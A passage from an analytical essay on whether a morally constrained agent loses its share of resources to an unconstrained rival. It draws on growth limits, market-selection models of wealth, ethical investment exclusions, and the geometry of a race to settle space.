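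The slower agent takes 1/(1 − ε) times as long to fill its territory, whatever G is. A fixed handicap also causes only a delay, as long as the agent keeps growing. Even the country that refuses automation and grows at 2 percent would fill its half after about 1,500 years. It would be far weaker than its neighbour for most of that period, so keeping its half would depend on the neighbour respecting the border.

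In this arrangement, a constraint can still reduce the final holding if it puts part of the territory off limits. An agent that will not build on a tenth of its land loses the use of that tenth, but the loss does not compound, however long growth lasts.

A proportional handicap of 10 percent can leave an agent with 5 percent of the Sun's output or with 50 percent, depending only on when ownership is settled. G must measure growth up to the moment when the agents divide the resources, which may be long before they use them. Suppose two sides fill the Earth with solar panels, a G of about 3,000, and then divide the rest of the solar system in proportion to their economies. With a handicap of 1 percent, the constrained side receives 48 percent and keeps it. If they had kept racing for every watt, it would have received 43 percent.

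Forethought discusses the same step for a country in the lead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controls the rest controls nearly everything in the solar system. A country that reached 90 percent of world output through better technology would normally lose its lead when technology stopped improving and the others caught up. If it claimed 90 percent of the solar system while ahead, the lead would become permanent. Early division therefore helps a constrained agent only if it comes before the agent has fallen far behind.

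New resources need not be divided in proportion to existing shares either. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the new resources, perhaps because the first to arrive has a large advantage. Going from 60 to 90 percent raises the odds from 1.5 to 9, which is 1.5 to the power 5.4. If the same power applied to a constrained side that began the division with 48 percent, it would get 39 percent of the solar system. Because of its small handicap on Earth, it would lose more share in this one division than during a further 3-billion-fold of ordinary growth.

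### How large G could become

With a shared pool, the compounding answer is right if G is enormous; otherwise the bounded answer is right. On Earth, heat sets a fairly low limit. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) emphasizes that a growing stock of computers produces heat in proportion to the scale and speed of its computation. Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at its usual rate, it would increase several thousandfold in a little over 400 years, and the Earth's surface would then be hot enough to boil water, whatever the source of the energy. Solar panels partly avoid the problem, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway, but they cannot collect more sunlight than arrives.

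Moving into space raises the limit but does not remove it. The best-known calculation is in Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009), and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* reproduces it. If the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms and contains most of the mass within a million light-years. At that size, the economy would need each atom to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

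Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), uses a slower rate of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years of such growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several present-day world economies. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. He concludes that growth as fast as today's cannot last long and will end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that soon runs into the limits.

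An economy can grow by getting more value from the same atoms, so counting atoms does not settle how far it can grow. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection in *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009). He imagined a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual-reality machine, inside which that person is a god. Physics limits how many states a lump of matter can be in, but it places no obvious limit on how much somebody might value one of them.

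Hanson doubted that any experience could be valuable enough. Suppose a person living at subsistence level can choose between a certain twentyfold rise in income and a gamble that pays 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence income, but only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up right. If wellbeing rises with the square root of income, a common way to represent caution about risk, the certain rise multiplies wellbeing by about 4.5. The gamble has a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of multiplying wellbeing by 10⁷⁰, so on average it multiplies wellbeing by 10. On this assumption, the person should take the gamble, even though they will almost certainly get nothing. Hanson thinks hardly anyone would value virtual reality that highly.

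In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky tried to be as generous as possible to the objection. He supposed that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagined one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach this level of value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. He admits this does not prove such growth impossible. But he thinks a civilization that understood what it valued well enough to come anywhere near these levels would quickly arrange matter in the best way and get close to the maximum, rather than improve by 2 percent a year for thousands of years.

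This argument is persuasive against 2 percent growth for ten thousand years, but much less so against a G well above 10¹³. In computing, for example, Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could make AI systems about 10¹³ times more effective on the same hardware. Chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. The software and efficiency gains, together with a 10¹⁴-fold increase in the power available to AI chips, would give a G of about 10³³. If a 1 percent handicap applied to all of that growth, an agent that started with half would end with 32 percent, compared with 43 percent for a G of 10¹³. With a 10 percent handicap, it would end with 0.05 percent.

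But G should include only growth that the handicap slows. If both agents can use the same software and chip designs, those improvements multiply both agents' resources and don't change the odds. Excluding them removes a factor of 10¹⁹ from G and leaves the 10¹⁴ that comes from power, so the 1 percent handicap again leaves the constrained agent with about 42 percent. If the agents keep their inventions secret and the constraint slows research, G is the full 10³³. For instance, a ban on experimenting on unwilling people might slow medical research for the agent that observes it, but if its rival publishes its own findings, the ban no longer lowers the constrained agent's odds. The constrained agent must then decide whether it may morally use those findings.

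Getting more value from fixed resources is also more like growing within a separate territory than racing for a shared pool. A rival that finds a way to get more value from its own stars takes nothing from its neighbour. If the value a star can yield has a maximum, the neighbour reaches it later. If there is no maximum, the neighbour's stars keep becoming more valuable, but it falls further behind in relative terms. This lag matters a good deal if the rival can use its greater wealth to buy or seize the neighbour's stars, and perhaps not at all if it cannot.

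Even when agents compete for something that grows without limit, the loss can be slow. Suppose that, after the two sides have divided the Sun's output, the value each can get from its holdings keeps growing forever, but only in proportion to elapsed time, so that after a billion years it is a billion times what it was after one year. With a 1 percent proportional handicap, the odds fall by a further 19 percent over those billion years. Growth of 2 percent a year would cause the same fall in about a thousand years.

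## Checking the calculation against models of wealth in markets

For almost a century, economists have asked who ends up owning everything if some investors save more or bet better than others. Their models include trade, which the share equation leaves out. An agent that trades can sell its assets, so its share can fall towards zero even in an economy that is not growing.

### Selection for patience

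Frank Ramsey raised the question at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 4 percent values a benefit next year about 4 percent less than the same benefit now. Families with discount rates below the interest rate save and their spending rises over time, while those with rates above it run down their capital and their spending falls. Ramsey assumed that some finite income gives a person all the satisfaction possible, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some lower income. Spending stops changing only when every family has reached one of these two levels, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

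Ramsey's thrifty class could contain many families. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) makes the stronger claim that the single most patient household ends up with all the capital. In his model, households cannot borrow and always prefer more consumption. As capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less, so the interest rate falls until it equals the lowest discount rate in the population. At that rate, the most patient household is content to keep its wealth constant. The others discount the future more heavily, so they spend their capital and then live on their wages.

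Becker showed only that this is the economy's one steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the economy reaches it from any starting distribution if households can adjust their saving continuously. If they adjust it only at fixed intervals, there are counterexamples, including one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

The link to the share equation is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. A household's spending then grows at the interest rate minus its discount rate. Suppose two households have discount rates of 3 and 4 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, their spending grows by 2 and 1 percent a year. Once the interest rate has fallen to 3 percent, the patient household's spending is constant and the other's shrinks by 1 percent a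 year. In both cases, the impatient household's spending falls by 1 percent a year relative to the patient household's, as it would with a fixed handicap of one percentage point. But this relative decline continues after growth has stopped, until the impatient household has nothing left to sell.

When resources are bounded, saturation protects an agent's share only if the agent lives within its income. An agent that keeps selling assets to pay for present needs will continue to lose share.

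Christiano's claim that competition selects for patience relies on the same mechanism, which can work for or against a morally constrained agent. A duty to relieve present suffering has the same effect as impatience, while concern for distant generations has the opposite effect. Suppose a scrupulous investor earns 4.9 percent a year with a discount rate of 2 percent, while her rival earns 5 percent with a discount rate of 3 percent. With logarithmic utility, her wealth grows at 2.9 percent a year and her rival's at 2 percent, so she pulls ahead despite her scruples. She would still fall behind an equally patient rival without scruples.

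Becker's result also depends on a fixed set of households. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) model an economy where new households keep arriving with no capital. In some versions of the model, the most patient households still own all the capital, but in others less patient households keep some permanently. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

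### The survival index

Investors also disagree about what will happen, and those who are wrong tend to lose money to those who are right. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied differences in patience and beliefs together. They first assumed complete markets, in which people can buy or sell, for every possible event, a claim that pays only if that event happens. They proved that patience and beliefs alone determine which traders survive in such markets.

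Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), combines the two in a survival index. In the simplest case, where each year's outcome is an independent random draw, a trader's index is

s = ln β − I.

Here β is the discount factor, the weight the trader gives to satisfaction next year relative to this year. The term I measures the error in the trader's beliefs. It is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one, and it is zero if the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption falls towards zero.

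Suppose two equally patient traders bet every year on the toss of a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair, and the other thinks heads has a 55 percent chance. With logarithmic utility, each trader divides the money they bet in proportion to the probabilities they believe, so the mistaken trader puts 55 percent on heads. The ratio of her wealth to the other trader's is multiplied by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, when heads comes up, and by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, when tails does. After one head and one tail, the ratio is 99 percent of what it was, so it falls by about 0.5 percent per toss on average, which is the value of I.

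If she thought heads had a 60 percent chance, she would lose about 2 percent per toss, which is four times the loss for twice the error. When a portfolio departs slightly from the fastest-growing one, the loss generally rises with the square of the departure, so an investor whose scruples change her portfolio only slightly should lose very little.

Greater patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. If the trader who believes in 55 percent has a discount factor of 0.98 and the correct trader has one of 0.97, their indices are about −0.025 and −0.030. The mistaken trader ends up with all the wealth, because she saves enough extra to cover her losses from bad bets.

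The losing trader's consumption shrinks to nothing even when resources are finite, and the proof uses this limit on resources. Marginal utility is the value that someone places on one more unit of consumption, and it is high for the poor and low for the rich. In complete markets, traders exchange claims until no further exchange would benefit both. Blume and Easley show that, as a result, the losing trader's marginal utility grows without limit relative to the winner's. The winner cannot consume more than the whole economy produces, so the winner's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The loser's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption shrinks to nothing.

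But the losing trader vanishes only because she trades. Every trader in the model receives income every year forever, and one who never traded could keep consuming it. The losing trader sells her future income, either to consume more now or to buy claims on events she thinks likelier than they are, and she considers each sale a good deal. An agent that has accurate beliefs and is as patient as its rival has neither reason to sell.

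The index also leaves out tastes, so someone who gets no satisfaction from luxury has the same index as an equally patient and well-informed hedonist. This is encouraging for constraints on how an agent spends its wealth, but a refusal to hold certain assets restricts how it invests. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) summarizes an earlier result, from 1992, that fits such a refusal better. The result compares fixed rules for saving and investing, whatever the motive behind them. The market selects the rule under which a trader's share of wealth grows fastest on average, and if only one trader uses the best possible rule, that trader eventually owns everything. An investor whose scruples forbid that rule therefore loses wealth share to one who follows it.

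Tastes matter more when resources grow without limit, because the index gains a third term that depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as a trader gets richer. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year. A 1 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by 1 percent for one trader, who has logarithmic utility, and by 2 percent for the other. The second trader expects to be richer later and to gain less from extra wealth then, and so saves less. To keep up, that trader needs a discount rate two percentage points lower than the first trader's. This effect disappears if growth ends.

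### Incomplete markets

In real markets, people cannot bet on everything. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient traders can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, while the other thinks that it triples their money. Given their preferences, the first saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the second saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, but the optimist saves more, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to hers grows by half every period. They start with equal wealth, and after nine periods the trader who was right has 2.5 percent of the total.

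If she could buy a claim that paid off when the optimist was wrong, she would take the optimist's money instead. Blume and Easley also cite an economy with only money and one risky asset, in which the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs. Economists have no general theory of who survives when markets are incomplete. A constrained agent might do better or worse than its handicap suggests. It might do better, for instance, if its principles make it save more.

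### How long selection takes

These theorems describe the limit as time goes to infinity, so they can't be used to estimate how long the process takes. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy where some investors know its average growth rate and others are persistently wrong about it. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken investors' share of wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, but with realistic numbers Yan found the process "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, a badly mistaken investor can come to dominate the market.

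In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang studied a case that looks more like a moral refusal. Their loss-averse investor dislikes losing money on stocks much more than he likes gaining it, so he doesn't buy any. After a century he still has, on average, more than half of his original share of wealth. If that share was small, his odds therefore take more than a century to halve. A 2 percent advantage in patience is enough for him to take over instead.

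Selection can also be fast. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, modeled investors who choose among many risky assets instead of one. An investor whose estimates of expected returns are off by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years. At that rate the odds halve about every six years. Small errors about many assets can add up. The same may apply to a scruple that affects hundreds of decisions, so the slow selection in models with a single risky asset is only weak evidence that scruples are a small handicap.

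Chance makes a small handicap hard to see. Suppose an investor's scruples lower her growth by 0.1 percentage points a year on average. Because her portfolio differs from her rival's, the gap between their yearly growth rates also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After a century, the handicap has cost her about 10 percent, but luck will typically have moved the ratio of their fortunes by about 20 percent in either direction. She has a 31 percent chance of being richer than her rival at that point, 16 percent after 400 years and 6 percent after a thousand.

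The handicap eventually outweighs luck because its total effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. After ten thousand years, she has about 3 chances in 10 million of being ahead. But the handicap takes 1,600 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, and it would take 6,400 if the random gaps were twice as large. A few decades of returns therefore cannot show whether a scruple like hers slows the growth of wealth.

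Chance can also cause large swings in wealth shares when nobody has a handicap. Suppose one trader thinks a fair coin lands heads 45 percent of the time and another thinks 55 percent. They are equally wrong, so they have equal indices, but they keep betting against each other. After a hundred tosses, a typical run of luck leaves one of them with 88 percent of their joint wealth. Blume and Easley prove that, given enough time, each trader will repeatedly come arbitrarily close to owning everything. A constrained agent can avoid such swings to the extent that its principles let it hold the same portfolio as its rival.

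The handicap in all these calculations is a gap in compound growth, which can be very different from the gap in average returns. Suppose a rival stakes everything each year on a venture that is equally likely to raise his wealth by 50 percent or cut it by 40 percent. His average return is 5 percent. But a good year and a bad year together multiply his wealth by 0.9, so he typically loses about 5 percent a year. An investor whose principles forbid reckless gambles, and who earns nothing, will almost certainly overtake him. Some economists have argued that reckless investors survive as a group because a few of them get very lucky. Blume and Easley reply that any finite group eventually has no lucky members left, and its share of wealth goes to zero.

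### What ethical exclusions cost

If many investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price falls, and anyone willing to buy them gets a higher return. An investor who avoids such companies usually gives up much less than that extra return, because the excluded companies are usually a small part of the market. Suppose they make up 4 percent of it and return 2.5 percentage points a year more than the rest. An investor who avoids them earns only 0.1 points a year less than one who holds the whole market, and her odds relative to that investor halve in about 690 years. Relative to someone who holds only the excluded companies, her odds halve in 28 years, assuming the concentrated risk doesn't reduce that person's compound growth.

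Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil and gas revenues, has long excluded some companies on ethical grounds. Responsible Investor's *NBIM takes 1.3% hit for ethical investments* reports a 1.3 percent loss from these exclusions, as of when the fund was worth about a trillion dollars. If this means that the fund was 1.3 percent smaller than it would have been without them, 53 such losses would halve its size relative to an identical fund without exclusions. That would take about 530 years if each loss built up over ten years, and 1,060 if each built up over twenty. If the figure means 1.3 percentage points of total return over a period when the fund grew, the halving time is longer still.

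Avoiding companies can also raise returns. The Norwegian fund sells some holdings because it doubts that their business models will last, and Net Zero Investor's *Circumstances can change* reports that sales connected with climate change had added 0.30 percentage points to its return on shares. The fund made these sales for financial reasons, so they do not show that ethical exclusions raise returns. But investors lose no money by refusing on ethical grounds to hold a harmful business that is also a bad investment.

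A constraint may not last long enough for its cost to matter. In 2025, interim guidelines replaced the fund's ethical rules after a political dispute over its investments and Norway's policy on Palestine. The Council on Ethics (2026) used to recommend exclusions, but until Parliament decides on new rules, it only passes information about companies to Norway's central bank. At the rates above, the old rules would have taken centuries to halve the fund's odds.

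The handicap may also shrink as scrupulous investors' share of wealth falls. The stocks they exclude are cheap because they don't buy them, so when they own less of the market, those stocks become less cheap and unscrupulous investors gain less from holding them. Suppose scrupulous investors start with 50 percent of wealth and a handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year, and the handicap falls in proportion to their share. After a thousand years they have 31 percent, compared with 27 percent under a constant handicap. After ten thousand years they have about 5 percent, compared with less than 0.01 percent.

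### Wealth after full automation

In Becker's model, households with no capital still earn wages. Suppose wages are 60 percent of all income and two households each earn half of them. The impatient one ends up owning no capital but still receives 30 percent of total income. If machines did nearly all the work and wages fell to 1 percent of income, it would receive half a percent of total income.

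Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without end. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies. The essay draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Among the biggest American university endowments, the larger ones earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel point out that concentrated ownership of capital makes incomes unequal only if capital earns a large share of income, as it would after full automation.

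If returns rise with size, a fund's ethical constraints may affect its growth less than its size does. Suppose large funds earn one percentage point a year more than small ones. A large fund that gives up 0.1 points for ethical reasons would still outgrow every small fund, though it would slowly fall behind a large fund without such constraints. A small fund that gives up the same 0.1 points would trail the large unconstrained fund by 1.1 points a year.

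The prediction is open to doubt on several points. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that it combines separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. Trammell's later essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, questions the premise that wages will disappear. Some goods require a human worker by definition, such as a concert where the human performer is part of the appeal. If rich owners spend much of their income on such goods, people without capital will keep a substantial part of total income.

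### From investors to civilizations

The arithmetic of compound growth applies to anything that reinvests what it gains, including civilizations and funds. But the measured loss in returns from avoiding some shares is a very poor guide to how much growth a civilization would lose by refusing to dismantle an inhabited planet or attack a neighbour.

Trade is the largest difference. An impatient investor loses her share by selling her future income to more patient people, and a court enforces the sale. Two civilizations in different galaxies could hardly make such a contract, since delivery might take millions of years and nobody could compel it. An impatient civilization would more likely use up its own stars early, which would leave it with less but give its rival nothing. A civilization that was patient, sold nothing and was never attacked would keep its share after saturation, however badly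 it invested.

Without a shared market, the constrained agent also loses the protection of prices. In a market, the handicap from avoiding certain shares shrinks as fewer people avoid them, because the price adjusts. But an energy source that a civilization refuses to use stays just as useful to its rival, however small the civilization becomes.

These market models probably understate what an unscrupulous rival can gain, because they assume that traders get richer by saving and betting well and that no one can steal. The assets also have owners from the start, so an investor who arrives late can still buy them at the market price. Unclaimed galaxies have no owner to buy from, and if the first civilization to arrive keeps everything it finds, one that arrives even slightly later gets none of the galaxy.

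## Calculating the loss in a race to settle space

A civilization that travels 1 percent more slowly than its rival may lose 3 percent of the galaxies it could have had, or nearly all of them, depending on how the two sides decide who owns what. The calculation starts with the number of reachable galaxies.

### The reachable universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship heading for a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that grows while it flies. Astronomers therefore often use comoving distance, which measures how far away things are now and ignores later expansion. On this measure, even light slows down as it travels and can only ever get so far. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light leaving Earth today can travel 16.5 billion light-years. The sphere of that radius is the reachable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies,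 less than 5 percent of those we can currently observe.

A ship that keeps to a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the distance light can reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a ship at half light speed can reach an eighth of the reachable universe, and one at a tenth of light speed can reach a thousandth. Expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so the ship must accelerate again to keep its speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a ship that accelerates once to half light speed and then coasts can reach about 4.0 billion light-years, while one that stops every billion years to refuel and accelerate again can reach 7.5 billion. A civilization whose principles forbade it to take fuel along the way would therefore lose about 85 percent of the volume it could otherwise reach at that speed.

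The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year a year, and about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of the total, pass out of reach forever. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. Expansion would cut off our own group of 55 galaxies from all the others only after some 150 billion years.

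*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) measures the loss from delay in human lives. Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers can run human minds. Because galaxies last for billions of years and human choices are likely to delay settlement by only years or decades, he concluded that utilitarians should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about how soon. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction or a similar permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord similarly finds that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. In an otherwise empty universe, a civilization that spent ten thousand years on moral reflection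 would lose about two millionths of what it could have reached.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, but recent observations have cast doubt on this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told him that he was even more confident than those odds that the team's interpretation was wrong. *Thermodynamic Parameterizations of Dark Energy in Light of DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) reports that the evidence in the first year's data ranged from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue researchers combined with the data, and that it grew stronger in the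 second release. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another project, the Dark Energy Survey, do not quite fit the standard model either. However, the expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) explains in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

The outcome of the race depends on whether the acceleration lasts. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that for any ratio between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. Above −1/3, that limit disappears. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of decaying dark energy to the data and finds a 93.8 percent preference for a future that may end with the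 universe collapsing. A collapse would also make the race finite, because time would run out. Even if expansion merely slowed and ships could travel forever, Ord expects that they would eventually meet other civilizations on every side, and that most matter might decay before they reached it.

### Shulman's speed argument

Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would keep up with the Locusts because a probe's purpose adds almost nothing to its weight. Any probe that settles new star systems must carry fuel, engines, shielding and the machinery to build more probes. It also needs an AI system, star charts and a large technical library, which might fill many exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The Eudaimonians' probes need all this plus an instruction to start producing welfare later. Shulman guessed that the instruction would add about a billionth to the data. It might be only an order to obey further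 instructions that travel behind the frontier.

Data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, so he estimated that the extra load might slow travel by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. At close to light speed, they would arrive less than four days late. Uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and supernovae would affect arrival times far more.

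Some probes could lose the instruction through copying errors, travel slightly faster and gradually replace the rest. Shulman replied that computers can compare several copies of their data and correct errors, so meaningful mutations would be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

To show why an infinite universe would be different, Shulman supposed that the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart. After 10 billion light-years of travel, a penalty of a trillionth would still be negligible. After a trillion trillion light-years, which is far beyond the point where the race ends in our universe, the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones and taken almost everything, except perhaps for much of a sphere billions of light-years across.

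The estimate of a trillionth is for the loss from having a different goal. Refusing to use certain means could slow a civilization much more. If its ships hop between stars 10 light-years apart at nearly the speed of light, and spend an extra month at each one checking for life, their average speed falls by about 0.8 percent. If they fly straight from galaxy to galaxy, a million light-years at a time, and spend ten extra years at each stop, their average speed falls by one part in 100,000.

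### A 1 percent penalty under two rules

Suppose a constrained civilization and its rival agree in advance to divide the sky, and each settles only its own half. With a speed penalty of 1 percent, the constrained side settles 97 percent as much volume as its rival, just as it would if space were not expanding. The missing 3 percent is a shell at the outer edge, about 165 million light-years thick if the rival travels at close to light speed. The constrained side gets 48.5 percent of the reachable universe.

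Now suppose there is no agreement, and whoever arrives first keeps what it finds. The two sides start at the same time, a distance D apart, and the constrained side's speed is lower by a fraction ε. A star at distance x from the constrained side and y from the rival goes to the constrained side if

x/(1 − ε) < y.

Toward the rival, the constrained side gets a little less than halfway, or about D/2. In the opposite direction, the rival starts D further back but keeps gaining, and it draws level at a distance of about D/ε. If D is 10 light-years and ε is 1 percent, the rival makes up one light-year in every hundred and draws level after roughly a thousand.

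The boundary consists of all the points whose distances from the two starting positions have the same ratio, and geometers have known since antiquity that such points form a circle in a plane, or a sphere in space. The diameter is D/2 plus D/ε. When ε is small, the second term is much the larger, so the radius is about

D/(2ε).

For D = 10 and ε = 1 percent, the radius of the constrained side's ball is about 500 light-years. The ball extends 5 light-years towards the rival and 990 light-years the other way. At the density of stars near the Sun, it contains about two million stars, out of at least 10²¹ in the reachable universe.

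This derivation ignores the expansion of space, which changes the result very little. If both sides hold constant speeds, the same geometry works with comoving distances. Expansion ends the race at 16.5 billion light-years, which helps the slower side only if the rival has not surrounded it by then.

We can calculate how small the penalty has to be for that. At a large distance r from both starting points, the constrained side arrives first only in directions where its head start is greater than the ground it has lost, εr. Directly away from the rival the head start is D, and it shrinks to nothing at right angles to that line. It follows that the constrained side gets a fraction (1 − εr/D)/2 of the sky at that distance. Averaged over a sphere of radius L, its share of the volume is

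1/2 − (3/8)(εL/D),

as long as ε is no larger than D/L. With D at 10 light-years and L at 16.5 billion, the share falls to 25 percent when ε is about 4 parts in 10 billion. At 6 parts in 10 billion the share is 12.5 percent, and the rival only just manages to close the gap behind the constrained side before the race ends. Beyond that point the share falls with the cube of the penalty.

Shulman's trillionth is well below this threshold. It would leave the Eudaimonians with 49.9 percent, and their ball would have a radius of 5 trillion light-years if the universe were large enough to hold it. But the extra month at each star or the ten years at each galaxy would be ruinous.

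The speed penalty that would cut the slower civilization's share to 25 percent rises in proportion to the distance between the starting points. It is 0.01 percent for two civilizations as far apart as the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years, and 1 percent for two that start about 250 million light-years apart. Two groups from the same planet have almost no distance between them, so even a penalty of a trillionth would make the slower one late everywhere, though only by days. Luck would then decide most contests. Random variation of about a thousand years in arrival times would outweigh any penalty much smaller than one part in ten million, even at 10 billion light-years. It could not make up for a 1 percent penalty, which at that distance means a delay of 100 million years.

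### When settled territory blocks the way

The D/(2ε) result assumes that the rival's ships can fly straight through the constrained side's territory to reach the stars behind it. If they have to go around, the constrained side does much better. Microbiologists have studied this kind of contest in growing colonies, where one strain cannot pass through ground that another occupies.

Hallatschek and Nelson (2008), in *Life at the front of an expanding population*, examined colonies of yeast and of the bacterium *E. coli* on flat dishes. Only the cells at the edge of a colony have room and food to multiply, so the pattern behind them stays fixed as a record of which cells were at the front. Cells of two colours start out mixed and soon separate into sectors. If the strains grow equally fast, chance moves the boundaries between sectors back and forth. In a round colony, several sectors can survive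 indefinitely because their boundaries move apart as the edge lengthens. A faster strain forms a sector that keeps widening, at an angle that depends on the square root of its advantage.

Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, derived the shape of these sectors from arrival times. The slower strain grows straight outwards at speed v₂, while the faster one grows along the slanting boundary at speed v₁. Both must reach any point on the boundary at the same moment. Let s be the faster strain's advantage in speed, v₁/v₂ − 1. For a colony that starts as a straight line, the angle φ of the sector satisfies

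tan(φ/2) = √(s(2 + s)).

A 1 percent advantage gives a sector of 16 degrees, and an 18 percent advantage gives a sector of 64 degrees. Korolev and colleagues used 18 percent in a computer simulation that they compared with a photograph of one of their yeast colonies.

In a round colony with starting radius R₀, each boundary curves into a logarithmic spiral. By the time the edge has reached radius r, the boundary has turned through an angle of √(s(2 + s)) × ln(r/R₀). If the faster strain starts from a single point on the edge, its two boundaries meet on the far side and enclose the slower strain at a radius of

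R₀ × exp(π/√(s(2 + s))).

A typical drop on a dish is about 3 millimetres across, so R₀ is about 1.5 millimetres. With an 18 percent advantage, the faster strain would enclose the slower one at a radius of about 23 centimetres, well beyond the edge of an ordinary Petri dish. With a 1 percent advantage, the radius would be 6,300 kilometres. The size of the dish protects the slower strain, much as Shulman expected the size of the universe to protect the Eudaimonians. In a shaken flask, where every cell competes with every other, the same small advantage would let the faster strain eliminate the slower one far sooner.

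The experiments support the theory. Korolev and colleagues tested it on yeast strains with a range of advantages, in colonies that started as lines and as circles. They also confirmed the relationship it predicts between a strain's advantage on a dish and its advantage in liquid. The *Supplementary information for "Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies"* (2012) describes a colony of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in which a faster variant arose spontaneously. A logarithmic spiral fitted the edges of its sector well.

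In their model, a colony's edge advances at a rate proportional to the square root of the product of its cells' growth rate and their tendency to wander. If two strains wander equally, a 2 percent advantage in growth gives about a 1 percent advantage in speed. In yeast, whose cells move mainly by pushing one another as they grow, the two advantages are probably about equal.

Chance and patchy terrain can help the slower strain for a while. Hallatschek and Nelson found that slower mutants sometimes "surf" on the front and become surprisingly common, though they never establish a permanent sector. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial ecology, adds that confining competition to the edge weakens selection for faster mutants. In the simulations of *Geometry-induced competitive release in a meta-population model of range expansions*, slower mutants persisted much longer on patchy terrain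 than on uniform terrain. Galaxies are also patchy, and these findings fit Shulman's point that noise can swamp a small penalty.

The spiral also applies in three dimensions, so we can use it for the two civilizations that start 10 light-years apart. With a 1 percent penalty, the rival needs about 4.3 million light-years to close the gap behind the constrained side if it cannot cross that side's territory, compared with about a thousand if it can fly straight there. The next table gives the constrained side's share of the reachable universe when the rival travels at nearly the speed of light, under the agreement to divide the sky and under both versions of the first-arrival rule.

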